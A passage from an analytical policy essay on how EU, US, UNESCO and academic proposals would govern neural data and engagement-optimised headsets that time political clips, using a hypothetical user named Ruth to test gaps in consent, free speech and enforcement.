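Colarocco's main argument is that stretching Europe's existing rules will not be enough. The AI Act bans manipulation only by AI systems, so a company could legally produce the same compulsion by tuning an endless feed through ordinary testing of different versions. The GDPR gives its strongest protection to listed kinds of data, but a company can infer a person's psychological weaknesses from data not on the list. No European law recognises control over one's own mind as a right in itself. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability*, a peer-reviewed paper, also criticises the AI Act for imprecise definitions and regulatory gaps.

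The point about AI systems is sound, and a headset company could exploit it by using a fixed rule instead of a trained model. For example, the rule could insert a clip whenever the ratio of two EEG rhythms passes a set level. Such a rule might not count as an AI system.

Colarocco's objection about inferred data is weaker for politics. The preamble to the political advertising regulation treats data as sensitive when a company uses them to class someone as holding certain political beliefs, even if the classification is wrong. The objection still applies to a score that estimates only how receptive Ruth is, because receptiveness is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data.

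Others start from existing law. Elizalde Carranza's *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, subtitled "Moving away from the neurorights debate", examines how four of the Act's bans could apply to neurotechnology, including those on manipulation and on sorting people by sensitive characteristics. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects mental integrity and freedom of thought, and the Commission says that the AI Act must be interpreted in light of the Charter. On this view, courts and regulators need to apply existing rights to new devices, and new rights would add little. The Emotiv ruling gives some support to each side, because the court relied on both the new amendment and older rights to privacy and mental integrity.

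Consumer law strengthens the case for existing rules. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices applies whether or not AI is involved, and it doesn't require significant harm. If the company had used the same timing to sell Ruth shoes, the directive could cover it. It could also cover the misleading description of the headset. But it protects people's decisions as consumers, which don't include how they vote.

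European law therefore has a gap, though a narrower one than Colarocco describes. The data laws can stop the company from using Ruth's brain signals without proper consent, and the political advertising rules can stop a paid campaign from using them in certain ways even if she consents. Only the AI Act's ban on manipulation deals with the influence itself, and it probably does not cover a changed vote.

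The legal gap is widest when no campaign pays. If the company dropped the campaign's contract and got every wearer's clear consent to rank clips by attention, the app would still show more of one party's clips if that party's supporters posted the most gripping ones. Unpaid posts by ordinary users generally fall outside the political advertising regulation. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, but this company is too small to be covered. The American and Chilean rules would do little once the wearer had agreed. This version could shift as many votes as the paid one. It is also the more ordinary product, because the software is designed only to hold attention.

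## Proposed safeguards for political choice, and the objections to them

Governments, ethics advisers and researchers have proposed rules for neurotechnology that go further than current law. None of the best-known proposals deals mainly with elections. How well they would protect political choice depends on whether they restrict collecting neural data, inferring mental states or influencing people through a closed loop.

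### Collecting neural data

On 11 November 2025, the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to a guide by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions, governments should require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares neural data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. Products such as earbuds with neural sensors should also have a simple way to opt out.

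Three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act, in September 2025. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to study neural data and recommend rules, including possible limits on profiling and targeted advertising. The bill would directly restrict only federal agencies, not companies. Agencies would have to follow new guidance when they buy or use neurotechnology. If every office involved took the full time allowed, that restriction would begin about two years and eight months after the bill became law.

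The MIND Act of 2025 was still in committee in June 2026, according to the tracking site PolicySoup. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Inferring mental states

A company can estimate someone's mood or attention without a headset. The UNESCO Recommendation therefore also covers data such as eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance when companies can use them to infer mental states. The FTC's study under the MIND Act would cover similar data.

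The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent panel that advises the European Commission, wants EU data protection law to define and protect both neural data and the inferences drawn from them. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists this among the five recommendations in the panel's statement of 8 September 2026.

Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, sets out a more detailed scheme. It would apply when three conditions hold:

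- Technology produces or substantially shapes a score, label, profile or similar output.
- Someone treats the output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, pays attention, intends or decides.
- Someone could reasonably link the output to an identifiable person.

The proposed rules would apply even to inaccurate output, because a wrong score can still cost someone a job. A company could not avoid them by calling an attention score "engagement". But the rules leave out ordinary personalisation based only on what people choose or do, so they presumably would not cover a feed like X's, even though that feed shifted some users' political views.

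Horiuchi uses seven questions to sort the systems that meet these conditions into four tiers. Each tier adds to the requirements of the one below it.

| Class | When it applies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No higher class applies | Explain what the system infers and its limits, allow deletion and share nothing by default |
| Tier 2 | The system is invasive, closely integrated with the body or always monitoring, reveals a "core attribute" to others, or affects vulnerable people | Get explicit, renewable permission, limit reuse and let people pause the system |
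| Tier 3 | The output affects a major decision, such as one about a job or credit, refusing would cost the person a lot, or an error could do serious harm that is hard to reverse | Test the system for its actual use, get an independent review and let people challenge the result |
| Presumptively prohibited | A closed loop could materially redirect someone's actions or choices without valid consent, or a company infers a core attribute covertly or coercively and uses it for a major decision or manipulation | Stop, unless an exception has legal authority, independent approval and no less restrictive alternative |

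Core attributes include mental health, intentions and political commitments, but not every momentary reaction. In the hypothetical campaign that times clips by brain signals, Ruth's attention score would therefore probably not be a core attribute. The ban on covert inference would apply if the software secretly inferred her political commitments or a weakness in her personality, and the company had designed it to exploit either in a way that impaired her judgement.

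The ban on closed loops fits the case better. Ruth never specifically agreed to the timing, and the software acts without a human decision. But the ban applies only if the loop can materially redirect her choice, and Horiuchi excludes low-impact changes to the order or content of what people see. Feeds and chatbots have had modest average effects on voters in experiments, so the company could argue that its timing falls below this threshold. Tier 2 would then apply, because the headset monitors Ruth continuously.

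### Influence through a closed loop

The Recommendation's provisions on consumer products come closest to covering engagement-optimised neural interfaces. *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, an Inside Privacy article by lawyers at Covington, reports that under these provisions governments should prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems "for manipulative purposes", restrict its use for nudging, ban marketing to people while they sleep and set specific rules for neuromarketing. The national commissions describe the same provisions more cautiously, as encouraging governments to address the ethical questions these practices raise. They add that rules should prevent manipulation, especially by devices that exploit the brain's dopamine reward system.

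In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the European Group on Ethics argues that protecting data is not enough. The group is concerned about whole systems of devices, models, cloud services and business practices that could infer hidden mental states and shape people's thinking through continuous feedback. It acknowledges that these capabilities are unevenly developed, and recommends checking whether existing EU rules are adequate. Examining the whole system would suit Ruth's case, because the headset, the attention score and the ranking software might each seem harmless to regulators separately.

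Experts launched the Cannes Declaration at an AI festival in the city in February 2026. The signatories include Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. DataEthics.eu's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of the Mind* explains that their target is generative AI that builds apparent relationships with users and appeals to their emotional weaknesses. They do not single out neural devices, but they are concerned about how AI shapes preferences as well as decisions. The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers only effects on behaviour and decisions.

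An earlier proposal, from the EU-funded research project TechEthos (2023), would extend the right to mental integrity in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights to cover unlawful manipulation of the brain through neurotechnology.

### Use in politics

The UN Secretary-General's 2026 report on neurotechnology (A/81/351) concerns justice systems, not elections. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), the report warns that governments could obtain recordings from gaming or wellness headsets and that prosecutors could use them in court. It calls for a ban on coercive and abusive uses of neurotechnology.

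The other proposals mention politics only in general terms or in passing.

| Proposal | Legal force | Closest reference to politics |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Non-binding guidance | Opposes using neurotechnology to force people to conform, for example because of their political opinions |
| MIND Act | Bill in committee | Asks the FTC for a framework to reduce misuse in areas including "public life" |
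| European Group on Ethics statement | Advice to the European Commission | Raises concerns about democratic accountability |
| Cannes Declaration | Public appeal | Treats manipulative AI as a danger to democracy and freedom of thought |
| Horiuchi's scheme | Academic proposal | Counts political commitment as a core attribute |

A rule designed for elections could ban the use of neural signals to choose, time or target political messages. No such rule appears in the MIND Act, Horiuchi's scheme or the published summaries of the other documents. European law already imposes part of such a rule on paid political advertising.

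### Whether brain data need special rules

Some researchers would regulate how information is used, whether or not it comes from the brain. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that this would protect people without obstructing basic research. Researchers currently face definitions of neural data that differ between American states. Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi in the Chilean case against Emotiv, points out that the company's policy let it keep recordings after users closed their accounts and share them for purposes the users had not specifically approved.

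Horiuchi defends a rule based on inference with an example of two job applicants. An employer rejects both because software has rated them emotionally unstable. One score comes from a brain-sensing device and the other from the applicant's writing and old social media posts. The scores look the same, are equally accurate and lead to the same rejection, but a law on neural data might protect only the first applicant. An employer could avoid such a law by using writing and posts instead of the device.

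This substitution is already possible to a limited extent. In one study that Horiuchi cites, language models estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own answers, so they accounted for about 8 percent of the variation between people. That is a weak basis for judging anyone, but an employer could still act on the estimates.

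Those who favour special rules reply that brain signals are harder to withhold than written posts, and that some devices enter the body or act on it directly. A device that reads and stimulates the brain could respond before the person has time to reflect. Special rules are also easier to apply, because an inspector can more easily tell whether a device measures the nervous system than whether a score is evidence of a mental state. But some advocates exaggerate the difference. An opinion piece in MedCity News compares moving from online feedback to neurotechnology with moving from propaganda to "pointing a gun at someone's thoughts". Current stimulation is much too coarse to justify that comparison, and most consumer headsets do not stimulate the brain at all.

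Horiuchi would keep some special protection within a common system that gave both job applicants the same basic safeguards. If the first employer used an implant, it would also have to meet requirements on bodily safety and removal. A closed loop would need an emergency stop and independent safety tests.

Horiuchi takes most seriously the objection that lawmakers should ban harmful acts directly and leave inferences alone. A ban on manipulation would work even if the software acted immediately and stored no score. Creating a legal category for mental-state scores might also make dubious ones look scientific. Horiuchi agrees that direct bans should take priority where lawmakers can define the harmful act, but argues that rules on inference can help earlier, by letting people challenge a score before anyone uses it and requiring companies to record how they produced it.

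For political persuasion, the case for regulating use is stronger than the case for regulating neural data alone. Chatbots can change opinions using only text, and no experiment has shown that adding brain signals makes them more persuasive. A law limited to neural data would not cover the methods with the best evidence of influence. Special rules make more sense for stimulation, which can affect people without giving them any reasons, and for stored brain recordings, which companies could later analyse for traits the wearer never meant to reveal.

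The dispute over special rules is separate from the older debate about whether people need new human rights, called neurorights. Elizalde Carranza reports that this debate seems to be ending, and that the Neurorights Foundation has removed a call for new rights from its website. At a discussion described in Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy*, Damien Eke argued that rules such as the EU's data protection law do not explicitly address neural data. The legal researcher Petra Zandonella countered that existing European privacy rights are broad enough and that a new right to mental privacy could create legal uncertainty.

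### Enforcement

UNESCO's advice on recommender systems would be hard to enforce if governments copied the words "for manipulative purposes" into law. A company that trained its app only to hold attention could truthfully deny that it meant to change anyone's politics. In simulations, recommenders rewarded for engagement learned to polarise their users without being designed to do so.

A ban on using neural signals to deliver political messages would be easier to check. Inspectors could examine which data the ranking software received and whether the attention score affected the delivery of political clips, without having to prove what the company intended or that anyone changed their vote.

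They would need good records to do this. The MedCity News article recommends testing and logging stimulation settings with the rigour used in aviation and drug manufacturing. Horiuchi would also require records of how a company calibrated its system, the system's intended use and any later changes. Responsibility would depend on who controlled each stage, so a headset maker and an app company could not avoid it through a contract between them.

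Inspectors would still have to decide which clips were political. A party's advertisement clearly is, but a clip about rising rents might be journalism, campaigning or a tenant's complaint. A ban on ranking any clip by brain signals before an election would avoid that decision, but it would also apply to non-political clips such as Ruth's dog rescues.

Companies and researchers can also move to countries with weaker oversight. Eke warned of "ethics dumping", in which questionable research shifts to such countries. Horiuchi's scheme would require expert reviewers, whom some countries may not have. Horiuchi also acknowledges that the scheme's thresholds are provisional and untested.

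### Free speech

Political argument is among the most strongly protected kinds of speech, particularly in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. Opponents of a ban on neural timing could cite that decision, because such a ban would also limit the use of data to make messages more persuasive.

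In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the court treated a platform's selection of posts as a form of expression, but it did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A feed ranked purely by Ruth's attention would resemble those feeds.

If a ban on using brain signals to time advertisements covered only political ones, it could be harder to defend in American courts, which are especially suspicious of laws that single out speech by its subject. Covering all advertisements might reduce that problem, but it would restrict many more businesses.

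Supporters could reply that the party could still publish its clip and show it to everyone. They could also appeal to the listener's freedom of thought, which Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises. The Cannes Declaration argues that this freedom must include protection from manipulation on an industrial scale, and Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* also calls for strengthening it. But courts would have to decide when persuasion becomes interference with thought, and a broad definition could cover an emotional campaign speech.

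### Medical use

A ban on every political use of neural signals would harm some patients. For example, a paralysed person who writes through an implant could not use it to contact a member of parliament. Any ban would need an exception for signals that people deliberately use to express themselves. Horiuchi's proposed prohibition on closed loops does not cover accessibility software that carries out a user's commands, but it could cover software that replaces the user's words without permission. This matters when AI completes people's sentences.

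An implant that adjusts its own treatment might measure a patient's brain activity and change the current many times a day. If this altered the patient's mood, it might also alter their interest in politics, but banning the treatment for that reason would be cruel. Horiuchi would allow it with specific consent that the patient can withdraw, and safety measures such as an emergency stop.

The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* recommends that EU law separate treatment from enhancement. This could protect medical devices from rules written for entertainment, but a company might then market an attention headset as a treatment for poor concentration to avoid those rules. It would be safer to exempt only the medical use, not the whole device, so that the company could not use the same readings to choose when to show political clips.

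### Whether consent can protect people

Most of these proposals rely partly on consent, which means little if people cannot realistically refuse. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) warns that treating neural data as tradable property could normalise demands for it in exchange for a job, insurance or a service. According to Horiuchi, the UNESCO Recommendation addresses companies that make access to a product depend on such data. An entertainment app could often solve this problem by offering an equivalent version that works without brain signals.

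Ruth also needs to know what she is agreeing to. The company can explain that it will use her attention to decide when to show her political clips. It cannot tell her which opinions she will hold in six months, because its software has not yet learned what will hold her attention, and the effect on her politics may depend on that.

Asking Ruth for permission again later may not help, because by then the system may have shaped her answer. If she agrees in January and supports the party by June, she may gladly renew her permission whether the clips gave her good reasons to change her mind or worked mainly by reaching her at receptive moments. A company could not use high renewal rates to tell the two cases apart.

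Under Horiuchi's rule that later consent cannot excuse earlier secrecy, the company could not use Ruth's June permission to justify hidden timing in January. The rule would not help Ruth if the company had explained everything from the start.

A break before renewal might work for some devices. Mr B.'s love of Johnny Cash disappeared when his stimulators stopped, so his doctors could have asked him about it with the current on and off. A feed's effects may outlast the break. When people stopped using X's algorithm, their political views did not shift back correspondingly, so a month without neural ranking might not return Ruth to the views she held in January.

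Ruth could instead decide in January that the app may never use her brain signals to deliver political clips. Holding her to that choice would restrict only one method of persuasion. She could still change her political views by reading, talking to friends or watching clips that everyone else sees. A company could make this restriction the default, but Ruth might later switch it off, influenced by other things the app had shown her.

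Lawmakers could ban some uses of neural data even when users consent. The MIND Act would ask the FTC to recommend uses that should be illegal "regardless of individual consent". Critics could reasonably object that adults may choose to hear persuasive messages, and be moved by them, without anyone else's permission. A narrow ban on using neural data to time political clips would restrict these adults very little, since they could still watch the same clips.

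Individual consent also cannot reveal effects across a population. In a hypothetical election, if 500,000 voters wear the headset and neural timing moves one in every hundred from one party to its main rival, 5,000 votes switch and the gap between the parties changes by 10,000. Each of those 5,000 wearers might have an ordinary explanation for changing their mind. To detect the effect, a regulator would need records from many wearers, including a group for whom the company had randomly switched the timing off.
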